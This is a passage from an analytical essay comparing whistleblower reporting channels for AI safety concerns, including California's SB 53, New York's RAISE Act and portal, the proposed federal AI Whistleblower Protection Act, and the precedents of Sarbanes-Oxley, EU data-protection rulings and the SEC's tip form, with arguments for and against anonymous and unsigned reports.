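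The statute doesn't specify how a covered employee must tell a manager about a concern. An employee who describes the problem in a chat message could therefore be protected from retaliation, even at a company like Anthropic that would not treat the message as a report. Only asking where the results are might not qualify for protection, because the question discloses very little.

Large frontier developers must also provide "a reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously. The standard for using this process is lower, since the employee only has to believe in good faith that the information indicates a danger or a violation of the same kinds. Good faith requires honesty, while reasonable cause also requires grounds that would persuade a sensible person. An employee who honestly misreads a log file could therefore use the internal process correctly and still be unprotected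 from retaliation if the company identified them.

Under SB 53, the company must give the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and on what it has done in response. If the reporter is anonymous, the company needs something like a two-way anonymous channel to send these updates. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. The monthly duty goes further than OpenAI's published policy on anonymous safety concerns, which has no deadline. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so monthly updates saying that the work continues might satisfy it.

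A frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights, for example by displaying a notice at work or by sending a written notice every year and making sure staff acknowledge it. This should help insiders like those AIWI interviewed, though a notice that goes only to covered employees may never reach someone like the engineer.

A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule favours employees, but it may be less useful to someone who reported anonymously, because the company can say it did not know who made the report.

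### Whether SB 53 asks too much

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* objects that SB 53 leaves out most people who work at AI companies, because it applies only to the largest developers, and that it protects only reports of catastrophic risk. The second objection is incomplete, because SB 53 also protects people who report violations of the law itself. But a covered employee who reported a lawful practice likely to injure 20 people would have no claim under this statute.

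AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that laws protect reports of "dangers to public health and safety", as New York's general whistleblower law does, and treats California's definition of catastrophic risk as a fallback. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* compares California's SB 53 unfavourably with the European tool. It argues that governments need accessible, anonymous external channels for AI reports, with enough staff who understand the technical issues.

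The limits can be defended. SB 53 adds to a general law that already protects employees who report violations, so people outside its narrow definition of a covered employee still have some protection. The Frontier Model Forum worries that broad definitions of an incident cause serious reports to get lost among minor ones, and the same concern applies to a low threshold. The people responsible for managing catastrophic risks are better placed than most of their colleagues to recognise one. A wider law would allow many more employees to disclose confidential technical information based on a mistaken impression.

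These arguments support the danger threshold better than they support the limit on who is covered. A law can require a serious danger without limiting coverage to certain jobs. The engineer would be just as credible on a different team. The general law does not fill this gap, because it protects reports of violations, and the hardest cases are dangers that involve no violation.

### New York's portal and the RAISE Act

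On September 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert asking people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices. According to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the alert is addressed to all workers with relevant inside knowledge and does not name a company. It directs these workers to the office's whistleblower portal, where they can file complaints without giving their names.

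This appears to be a portal the office has run for years for reports of all kinds of misconduct. Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019) reports that the portal opened in October 2019 and lets people exchange messages with the office anonymously. The office said it was the first government agency in the United States to offer this. Constantine Cannon's *New York Poised to Become One of Most Whistleblower-Friendly Places* describes a form where people explain the misconduct and can attach files.

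The accounts from 2019 mention no requirement for a signature or a minimum amount of evidence, but they do say that anyone reporting anonymously had to download Tor, a browser that hides a user's location, and use a unique code to communicate with the office. A software engineer would have little trouble with this. An office manager at the same company might give up, or install Tor on a work laptop and attract the security team's attention.

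Urban (2019), in *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"*, doubted that anonymity would increase complaints as much as some people expected, because people close to the events could still identify the source from the information in a complaint, as they might identify the engineer from the test results.

The Attorney General can act on a tip only if it concerns something within the office's powers. Mondaq lists the laws the office has in mind, including the SHIELD Act (the state's data security law) and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The office also has broad civil powers over privacy and other violations of law. A report that a company's model is dangerous but lawful could still be informative, though it is less clear what the office could do about it.

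That will change somewhat on January 1, 2027, when the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. It will require large AI developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, so a tip that a company is not doing so will concern a possible violation of the act. In November 2026 James also set up a unit to lead enforcement of the act and provide technical expertise for investigations (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). Someone who receives a two-line report about a missing biological test could then ask the unit's specialists about it.

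The RAISE Act creates a second route for individuals. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the Act gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to IRMI, the Act requires a mechanism for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model.

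These demands are modest for a developer with a legal department, though a member of the public may find the second difficult because it asks for a legal classification as well as an account of what happened. The third asks only for plain language, but a person who cannot answer the second may never reach it. The engineer would be stuck because she has no incident to describe. The list does not include the reporter's name, a signature or supporting documents, although the new office could add requirements when it designs the form.

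New York's RAISE Act does not let individuals sue a company that breaks it. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reports that an early version of the bill would have prohibited large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. It is unclear whether the final act kept this protection. Employees may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which AIWI considers a good model because it covers dangers to public health and safety.

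### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress on May 15, 2025, would protect more people than SB 53 does. It would cover independent contractors as well as current and former employees of AI companies, whatever their jobs, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Both the engineer and an outside evaluator working under contract could benefit.

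Under the bill, the reporter would need to reasonably believe that the conduct was an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a failure or lapse that could let someone steal or hack AI technology, or let a foreign entity acquire it. Violations include breaches of federal law on the development or use of AI, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose. Such a failure would count even if it broke no law, and the bill does not appear to require a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

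*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) shows why this matters with the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law would have offered him little help. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed the 2024 open letter about this gap in the law.

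The wording about a failure to respond could still be an obstacle, because the engineer would have to point to both a specific danger and an inadequate response by the company. At first she has only a missing file. Her position would improve if she told a manager that the test seemed to be missing and the manager did nothing. A record of that conversation might then be important.

Congress has not passed the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, and there is no sign that it has advanced since.

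Another proposal could change the state laws before this one passes. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which also included protections for whistleblowers, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. They later divided it into several bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would override, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models, and that Trahan's office expected this to affect the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is uncertain whether the draft would also remove SB 53's protection for employees. If it removed only the safety rules, employees would keep a right to report violations, but of fewer rules.

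### Requirements by channel

Only the AI Office's channel for downstream providers requires a signature. The published requirements don't mention a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the US securities regulator's tip form includes. For California, the table shows only what SB 53 itself requires.

| Channel | Identity | Medium | Attestation | Evidence threshold | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
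| AI Office whistleblower tool | Anonymous reports accepted | Online tool, with optional files | None stated | Suspected violation or danger; no proof needed | Receipt in 7 working days, remit in 14, follow-up in 3–6 months |
| AI Office complaint tool | Name and contact details | Online form with mandatory fields | None stated | Country and detailed description | Reference number; notice if outside remit |
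| AI Office channel for downstream providers | Name and contact details | Form sent by email | Signature | Reasons and enough information to assess the claim | Reference number; notice if outside remit or ineligible |
| Internal channel under SB 53 | Anonymous reports accepted | Company decides | None required | Good-faith belief | Monthly updates |
| Report to California's Attorney General under SB 53 | No rule | Hotline or other means | None required | Reasonable cause, as a condition of protection | No rule |
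| New York Attorney General's portal | Anonymous reports accepted | Online form, with optional files | None stated | None stated | Two-way messages; no deadline stated |
| RAISE Act incident reports, from 2027 | Not among the required items | Four required items | Not among the required items | Reasons why the incident qualifies | None stated |

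## The case for accepting reports in any form

Most of these channels accept anonymous reports, and few require documents. Some people want all channels for AI safety concerns to accept a report even if it is spoken, anonymous or submitted without proof. Channels could still close a weak report after triage, but they would not reject it because of its form.

Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the best-known demand of this kind in an open letter issued on June 4, 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. They didn't define "verifiably", but the word suggests that staff should be able to check that nobody can trace them, without trusting the company. OpenAI already had its Integrity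 Line, but reports made through it go only to OpenAI.

Seven of the 13 signers gave their names. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld theirs, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if staff feared for their jobs.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, explained the reasoning in a statement that the blogger Zvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*. Hilton gave the example of a team with too little time to finish the work that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires. An employee who sees the company break such a commitment has "no one to turn to but the company itself", and may have no anonymous channel for reporting conduct that isn't criminal. Saunders (2024), another signer, presented the letter's demands to the US Senate that September.

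The signers also offered a bargain in which staff would be free to go public until an adequate anonymous process exists, and would use that process first once it does. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that this would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they saw fit, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. This is a serious objection to public disclosure, but it has much less force against a private report to a board or a regulator. Achiam agreed that some form of whistleblower protection has to exist.

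*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), AIWI's best-practice guide, applies the same idea to legislation. It recommends that the law protect a disclosure whether it was spoken or written, whatever the person's motive, and even if someone else had already disclosed the information. It would also protect "duty speech", the concerns people raise as part of their job. Otherwise a company could argue that a tester who warned of a danger during a launch review was only doing their job and so wasn't protected. But Ganz and Koch keep one evidence threshold, reasonable belief. Unlike the letter's signers, they don't ask for protection for going public, because they know of no US precedent for it.

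### The steps of the argument

None of these sources sets out the whole argument, but together their reasons amount to four claims.

1. Missing a severe hazard costs far more than an inquiry that finds nothing. This is partly a value judgement, though the cost of inquiries is an empirical matter.
2. The people who know most about a hazard are easy to identify and punish, because few people have access and the industry is small. This is empirical.
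3. Early signs of danger are uncertain, and people often have no documents to prove them. This is also empirical.
4. An investigator can improve a weak report by asking questions, but cannot question someone who never came forward. How often questions help is empirical, while the rest is true by definition.

The conclusion also depends on a fifth claim, that some people who now stay silent would report if reporting were easier or safer. Experiments that measure how many reports arrive can test this claim.

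### The cost of a wasted inquiry

Suppose an inquiry costs $20,000 in staff time and a missed hazard would cost $100 million. The inquiry is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of uncovering such a hazard. These figures are invented, but even if the inquiry cost ten times as much, the chance would only need to exceed 1 in 500.

This calculation treats each report separately, as if investigators had unlimited time. The whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort its tips, which would mean roughly 500 to 800 tips per employee per year. With so few people sorting tips, a vague one also delays the investigation of better ones.

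Beri and Baker recommend giving an AI whistleblower office enough staff and money to avoid this. They also argue that false tips do little to weaken compliance as long as the office rarely punishes a company because of one. That may be right, but it doesn't address the delay. The problem should be smaller inside an AI company. At NAVEX's median rate, a company of 2,000 people would receive 33 reports a year and would have time to ask a few questions about each.

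### Retaliation and the demand for anonymity

Most of the evidence that whistleblowers suffer for reporting comes from outside AI. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower organisation, and one from Wikipedia. They included only cases from 1970 onwards. The sample ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, and about three-quarters of the cases were American. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, such as the person's motives and what happened to them.

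Beri and Baker gave a range where the sources were unclear, so their figure of 57–67% for retaliation means 17 clear cases and up to three more. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). At least four people received death threats.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) are known to have sought anonymity. Beri and Baker nevertheless recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips, sent through a lawyer or an online platform, and use cybersecurity measures to protect the senders' identities.

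Beri and Baker explain the low figure partly by the choice of famous cases, since a story with a named hero attracts more attention. This could easily account for it. If half of all whistleblowers were anonymous, but those who gave their names were seven times as likely to become famous, a list of famous cases would be about 13% anonymous. Their other explanation is that distress impairs whistleblowers' judgement. They cite a study in which 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems, but this doesn't show that stress leads people to give their names.

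The 13% is therefore no reason to reject anonymous tipping, but the data don't show that it works either. All four anonymous whistleblowers went to journalists or WikiLeaks rather than to an official tip line like the one Beri and Baker propose. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed. Four cases are also too few to show whether anonymity reduces retaliation.

Anonymity should also matter most to people who would otherwise keep quiet, but a sample of successful cases contains none of them. Beri and Baker collected some information on colleagues who stayed silent, but it was too sparse to publish. The recommendation therefore depends on the reasoning that hiding a name makes reporting less risky for the person. That is plausible, but an anonymous form does not help with the doubt that anyone will act on a report. At least 12 of the 30 had this doubt, nearly as many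 as the 13 or more whom the fear of retaliation discouraged.

Retaliation could be especially harmful to people who work in AI. Beri and Baker describe the industry as relatively tight-knit, so a reputation for disloyalty may follow someone to their next employer. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported pay data in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. They also note that many technology workers in the United States are not citizens and can lose their visas if they are dismissed. None of this evidence shows how often companies retaliate.

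### When only one person could know

Anonymity gives the engineer little protection if few people could have seen the test results, and companies can search for a source. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had given a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents so it could compare them with news articles and identify who had access to the leaked information. The story came from a single unnamed person, according to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases in which insiders spoke to journalists.

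Supporters of anonymous channels have some partial answers. Sometimes several people know about a problem and each believes they are alone. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that a service called Psst tries to match potential whistleblowers with like-minded colleagues they may not know. An investigator can also disguise the source of a question, for example by requesting every safety test for the last five releases instead of only the missing pathogen test. Ganz and Koch would extend legal protection to anyone the company perceives as a whistleblower, including a colleague it wrongly suspects.

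Anonymous reporting can't hide someone who is the only possible source. That person needs protection from retaliation more than anonymity, and a company should warn them, before they report, that they could be identified. But requiring a name would not make them any safer, and it would expose others whom anonymity could protect.

### When the employer denies knowing

Suppose the engineer reports anonymously, loses a promotion two months later and sues. The company can deny knowing she was the reporter, which would be harder if she had given her name. Beri and Baker mention that whistleblowers may choose to go public partly because being named makes retaliation easier to recognise and may deter it.

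Ganz and Koch recommend a legal presumption, modelled on California's SB 497, that any dismissal, demotion or discipline within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation. If losing the promotion counted as an adverse action, the engineer would not have to show why she lost it. But she would still have to show that she made the report, and the company could try to rebut the presumption by proving that it didn't know she had made it. Records of the company's attempts to trace the source would help her. Their guide does not explain how the presumption would apply to anonymous reports.

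Anonymity makes retaliation against an employee who reports a safety concern less likely but harder to prove. A channel that accepts both anonymous and named reports lets her choose between these risks. She can also start anonymously and give her name later, but she cannot withdraw her name once she has given it. However, if she gives it only after losing a promotion, that would not prove that her manager already knew she had made the report.

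### Uncertain signs and follow-up questions

People may notice a danger in AI before they can prove it. Beri and Baker point out that before anyone has released or used a system, its developer may struggle to tell whether they have reasonable cause to think it is high-risk. They suggest that a whistleblower office include advisers who can help people decide.

Their 30 cases offer little support for this claim, since nearly all the whistleblowers knew the general scope of the wrongdoing. They also had time to learn it, because the median duration was three years among the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date. By contrast, a decision to release a model may leave staff only days to act.

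One of AIWI's cases is closer to the engineer's situation. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and that testers had examined earlier versions of models instead of the released ones. AIWI notes that METR, which had tested OpenAI's models, corroborated the account. The account didn't need a single document or a broken law to be worth investigating.

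A report can also look weak because its author isn't free to say more. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the charges in the Right to Warn letter seemed thin because the signers' agreements with their companies prevented them from giving details. Reviewers who judged the signers only on the letter would have missed whatever the signers could have told an investigator in confidence.

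AIWI sees its cases as evidence that insiders increasingly prefer anonymity. It reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and has published 22, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. It chose the 16 from 30 anonymous cases it tracked between March 2025 and February 2026. Because the named cases span nearly a decade and the anonymous ones a single year, AIWI concluded that anonymous reporting is "now far outpacing public disclosure".

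These numbers cannot show a trend, because AIWI has no comparable count of anonymous cases from earlier years and journalists have long relied on unnamed sources. Some of the 16 cases are also poor examples of anonymous safety reporting. One concerns delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centres, and another includes public criticism from Achiam under his own name.

The cases show that insiders will talk about serious problems when they can keep their names from the public. More than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider about requests for child sexual abuse material. An unnamed Meta employee revealed a 200-page policy that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta then confirmed the document and revised it. AIWI relied on public information and did not ask the companies to confirm its accounts.

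Journalists could question these people, compare their stories and ask for documents, which supports the claim that questions can turn a vague concern into a usable report. But the journalists probably knew who many of their sources were. Those disclosures were confidential rather than anonymous, so we can learn little from them about what an investigator can do with an unsigned note from someone who never replies. The case for accepting weak reports is therefore much stronger for a two-way anonymous channel than for a one-way form.

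### The Sarbanes-Oxley precedent

US law has required something similar for accounting since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The Act requires every listed company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to give employees a way to submit concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. According to *Senate Report 107-205*, Senator Debbie Stabenow added this requirement by amendment to protect whistleblowers.

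In its 2003 rule implementing the requirement, the SEC reasoned that directors depend on managers for information, that managers may not want to report their own questionable practices, and that employees may keep quiet for fear of reprisal. It said a channel to the audit committee could warn directors before a problem becomes serious. The same reasoning applies to an AI company whose directors learn about safety tests from the managers who want to release the model.

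The SEC did not prescribe any procedure, because a small firm and a multinational would need different ones. Most who wanted detailed rules were consultants and other companies that sold reporting services, though several investors agreed. The SEC also refused to limit the channel to employees who work on financial reporting. A safety rule modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley would therefore open the channel to the engineer, whom California's SB 53 probably leaves out.

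Enron is a weaker argument for anonymity than it may seem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002) describes several people who spoke up. After Sherron Watkins, a senior employee, reported accounting irregularities, the company asked its lawyers about the risks of dismissing employees who made such reports. They replied that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. A risk manager said he had warned of improper partnerships from 1999, orally and in writing, and that the company then cut him off from financial information. The company didn't act on these reports. An anonymous channel might have protected the people who made them, but fixing the accounts would have required an independent recipient with the power to investigate.

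The Act shows that Congress and the SEC considered anonymous reporting practical for thousands of companies, but not that the channels brought in more true reports. A company could satisfy the rule with a hotline that its staff don't trust. Dworkin argues in *SOX and whistleblowing* that the Act's provisions for whistleblowers, including anonymous reporting, give only an illusion of protection, and that almost nobody who sought a remedy for retaliation under the Act had succeeded.

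## The case for requiring a name, a signature or documents

Some European regulators objected when American companies extended the hotlines required by Sarbanes-Oxley to their European offices. The regulators worried more about the people accused than about the callers, and they wanted callers to give their names. The SEC goes further with people who want a reward for a tip, and asks them to sign under penalty of perjury. Even someone who accepts that retaliation is common can hold that an unsigned note with no evidence is often useless to an investigator and unfair to an innocent colleague.

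### Names, signatures, set fields and documents

If a report has a name on it, an investigator can call the reporter back. An investigator who knows that the engineer wrote the one-line email can ask her the same day which folder she looked in. Some reporters go on helping for months. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a group of whistleblowers who met its staff many times and helped widen an investigation. Another whistleblower explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC picked these cases because they went well, and they are evidence for the value of staying in contact, which a reporter can sometimes do without giving a name.

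Giving a name can also protect the reporter, because the company can watch for retaliation and cannot later deny knowing who reported. But the reporter has to trust the recipient, and the law can help only a little with that. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires recipients, with narrow exceptions, to keep confidential the reporter's name and any other detail that could reveal it.

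The argument for requiring a signature is that it should deter more liars than honest people. An anonymous liar risks almost nothing by accusing a rival. If the same person has to sign under penalty of perjury, the lie could lead to prosecution, while an honest reporter who turns out to be wrong has committed no crime. The argument holds only if honest people understand the declaration. The engineer doesn't know that anyone skipped the test, and she may think that signing means swearing that someone did. Experiments would need to test whether such requirements deter more false reports than true ones.

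Set fields make reports comparable. The SEC can report that filers classed 28% of their tips in fiscal 2025 as market manipulation and 27% as offering fraud because its form gives them categories. An AI company whose form had fields for the model and the test could notice that three people had reported gaps in the same release. But a company that receives 33 reports a year could notice that by reading them all, so this argument is much stronger for a regulator that receives thousands.

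Documents let an investigator check a claim without relying on the reporter's memory or honesty. They are most valuable when nobody can reach the reporter again. A channel could therefore let reporters provide either a name or documents, instead of requiring both.

### Fairness to the accused

Suppose an anonymous report claims that the engineer's colleague faked the entry on the release checklist. Investigators copy the colleague's email and interview his team, and his teammates begin to avoid him. A week later the results turn up on the restricted server. He did nothing wrong, and he may never find out who accused him.

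The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data-protection authorities, warned in its *Opinion 1/2006 on the application of EU data protection rules* (2006) of a very serious risk that colleagues would stigmatise the accused person, possibly before he knew of the accusation and before anyone had checked it. It noted that existing rules on whistleblowing protected the reporter and did not mention the accused.

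Requiring a name helps the accused because the investigator can ask how the reporter knows, and whether the reporter and the accused have quarrelled, before interviewing anyone else. It would help the accused more if he could see the name, but under the Opinion he could not obtain it unless the reporter had lied maliciously.

The Article 29 Working Party also recommended protections for the accused person that work just as well when the report is anonymous. The company should tell him about the accusation as soon as possible, unless he might destroy evidence. It should let him correct errors, and it should quickly delete personal data from reports it finds baseless.

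A good investigator can often spare someone an accusation by looking for the missing file first. Many AI safety reports concern a system or a gap in the records and need not accuse anyone. Fairness is a strong reason to ask for more than an unsigned sentence when the reporter accuses a particular person of lying, but a weak one when the reporter writes only "I can't find the test results".

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

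A report about AI can itself be dangerous. A tester might attach the model's answers to questions about making a pathogen. If the answers are accurate, everyone who handles the report gets them, including the staff of an outside hotline provider. Other attachments might reveal code or training methods that competitors would pay for.

A recipient who knows the sender can check whether that person was entitled to have the material, ask whether there are other copies, and arrange a safer way to receive the rest. The recipient of an anonymous upload may not know whether it came from a worried employee or from someone who broke in.

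This argument supports identifying the sender but counts against requiring documents, because the more evidence reporters must send, the more dangerous material the channel collects. Anthropic already tells reporters to leave out sensitive code. A regulator could borrow a question from *Form TCR*, the SEC's form for tips, complaints and referrals, and ask filers to describe the supporting material they have and say where the rest is.

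### The French refusals of 2005

On May 26, 2005, the French data-protection authority, CNIL, refused to authorise reporting schemes at McDonald's France and CEAC, a French affiliate of the American company Exide Technologies. CNIL (2006) explained in its annual report that it had feared an organised system for informing on colleagues.

The law firm Latham & Watkins (2005) described both schemes. Exide would have let all its employees worldwide telephone or email a service provider in the United States, with or without giving their names. McDonald's planned to take reports by post or fax from about 1,000 employees, most of them white-collar. The firm attributed the strength of the French reaction partly to memories of anonymous denunciations during the Second World War.

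According to Latham & Watkins, however, CNIL treated anonymity only as an aggravating factor. It also considered the schemes disproportionate, because France already had auditors, labour inspectors and courts to enforce the rules, and unfair, because the accused would hear of the accusation too late to object to the company's recording it. McDonald's had offered to inform the person within two working days, and Exide as soon as possible, but CNIL found neither offer sufficient. By that reasoning CNIL would have had to refuse almost any hotline, even one that took every caller's name, so the decisions support identity requirements less than they first seem to.

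The refusals created a conflict for companies listed in the United States, because American law required the anonymous channel that French law now seemed to forbid. CNIL consulted the SEC, French ministries, employers and unions, and issued guidance that November. It recommended that companies limit their schemes to accounting, auditing, banking and corruption, and not encourage anonymous reports. Companies could wait to inform the accused until they had secured the evidence. From December, a company that followed the guidance only had to file a declaration online.

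In May CNIL rejected a two-day delay, but by November it was recommending a delay of no fixed length. It still denied that it had reversed itself, on the grounds that anonymous reports were supposed to remain the exception.

### Opinion 1/2006

CNIL's guidance became the basis for the European Opinion, which the Working Party adopted on February 1, 2006. The Article 29 Working Party gave six reasons why anonymity might be a bad solution:

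- Colleagues may guess who made the report anyway.
- Investigators find it harder to look into a concern when they cannot ask further questions.
- An organisation can more easily protect someone from retaliation if that person reports openly.
- People may concentrate on the reporter, and perhaps suspect malice, instead of on the concern.
- The organisation may develop a culture of malicious anonymous reports.
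- Relations at work may suffer if employees know that anyone could report them anonymously at any time.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The first explains why anonymity sometimes fails, but it is no reason to require a name. The second was a serious problem for schemes that relied on post and fax, but is a smaller one for a two-way mailbox. The last two are predictions about how people behave, and the Opinion offers no data for them.

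The Working Party concluded that, as a rule, reporting schemes should carry only identified reports, because European law required companies to collect personal data fairly. It made a large exception because some people cannot give their names or are not psychologically ready to, and because anonymous complaints reach companies whether or not a scheme invites them. It therefore advised companies not to advertise anonymity, but to promise confidentiality to anyone who makes contact and accept an anonymous report if the person still prefers that. It said companies should treat anonymous reports with special caution and might need to investigate them faster because of the risk of abuse.

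So the Opinion made named reports the default but did not strictly require a name, since an anonymous report could still be accepted. Even this worried the SEC, which asked whether the Opinion would discourage the anonymous reports that American rules called for. Peter Schaar of the Working Party replied in a July 2006 letter, part of which Compliance Week published. The Opinion presumably did discourage such reports, although companies could obey both sets of rules. A later legal article, *Whistleblowing and data protection principles*, concludes that doing so was fairly easy.

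The Opinion covers only accounting, auditing, bribery and financial crime. The Working Party put off considering workers' health and safety and threats to the environment. It wanted companies to weigh the seriousness of the alleged offence against the consequences for the accused, but the Opinion does not weigh them for dangers to life. Citing the Opinion in favour of named reports about pathogen tests therefore extends it to a kind of harm it left out.

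### How far the law has moved

Most European authorities that deal with whistleblowers now work under laws that allow anonymous reports. NEIWA's *Results of the Working group on Whistleblower's reports* (2025) surveys a network of these authorities. Of the 28 that responded (some countries have several), 20 have laws that explicitly allow anonymous reports. Four, in Bulgaria, Croatia, Latvia and the German-speaking Community of Belgium, have laws that forbid them. The other four have laws that don't address the question or that set conditions. Dutch law, for example, accepts an anonymous report only through a lawyer or a confidant. France now allows anonymous reports, and a 2022 decree sets out how companies and authorities should handle them.

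Newer laws also weaken two of the Working Party's reasons. Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovakia and Ireland legally protect anonymous reporters who are later identified, so reporters do not have to give their names at the start to be protected. Of the 23 authorities that answered a question about follow-up, 11 have a tool for writing back to an anonymous reporter.

The problems authorities mentioned most often were too little information and doubts about credibility, which make follow-up hard. Some channels still require a name for this kind of reason. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, the AI Office needs complainants' identity and contact details to assess and handle their complaints properly.

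### The SEC's form

The SEC's tip programme is a useful test of the case for formality because it combines a declaration under penalty of perjury, a check on identity and a long form. The SEC estimates that this form, Form TCR, takes an hour and a half to complete.

The form begins with the filer's name, address, occupation and contact details, followed by questions about the person or company under suspicion. The filer must give the date, choose a category, state all the relevant facts and explain why they amount to a violation of federal securities law. Other questions cover how and from whom the filer got the information, whether they have told their employer or another agency, and which documents could reveal the filer's identity. There are also questions about eligibility for an award, such as whether the filer works for a regulator or is under criminal investigation.

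At the end, the filer declares under penalty of perjury that the information is "true, correct and complete to the best of my knowledge, information and belief". The filer can be prosecuted only for a knowing and wilful falsehood, so the engineer could honestly sign a statement that she had looked for the results and not found them.

But the SEC requires the signature only from people who want to be considered for an award. Anyone else can leave the declaration blank and omit their name, though the form warns that missing information may affect how the SEC evaluates the tip. US workplace-safety inspectors also accept unsigned complaints, but they do more for signed ones. The AI Office's form for downstream providers is stricter, since everyone who uses it has to sign.

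Someone who wants both an award and anonymity must go through a lawyer. Suppose the engineer believes her company misled its shareholders about its safety tests. She shows the lawyer a valid passport or driving licence and signs the declaration. The lawyer checks her identity, reviews the form and certifies having done both, then submits the tip without her name and keeps the signed original. If the SEC suspects that she knowingly lied, it can demand the original, and the lawyer has seven days to hand it over. She must consent to this in advance and cannot withdraw her consent.

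The SEC calls a tip sent through a lawyer anonymous, but the lawyer knows the whistleblower's name, so the tip is really confidential. It still meets several demands of people who favour formality. Someone can answer the SEC's questions, a whistleblower who lies can be identified, and a lawyer has put their own name to the tip. The process takes the whistleblower more time, and she may have to pay legal fees.

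### Tips and awards

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips received | About 24,980 | About 27,000 |
| Tips from the two heaviest filers | Over 14,000 | About 12,000 |
| Tips from everyone else | About 11,000 | About 15,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Total awards | Over $255 million | Over $60 million |

Two people sent the SEC about 7,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2023, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*. The same two filed more than half of all tips in fiscal 2024 and about 44% in fiscal 2025. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many people report. Between 2024 and 2025 the total rose by only 8%, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third.

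Leaving these two filers out also cuts the SEC's apparent workload for fiscal 2024 from 500–800 tips per employee to roughly 220–370, which is still a lot for one person. Staff could presumably learn to recognise the two filers' tips.

The option of a sworn declaration clearly did not keep the number of reports low. Whether it reduced the number is harder to tell, because the programme also pays successful whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million. Many people would spend an hour and a half on a form for a chance at the $1 million to $3 million they would receive if the SEC collected $10 million. A company that copied the form without the reward would require the same work but remove one of the main reasons for doing it. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay a similar share, so their proposal would at least keep the reward alongside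 the form.

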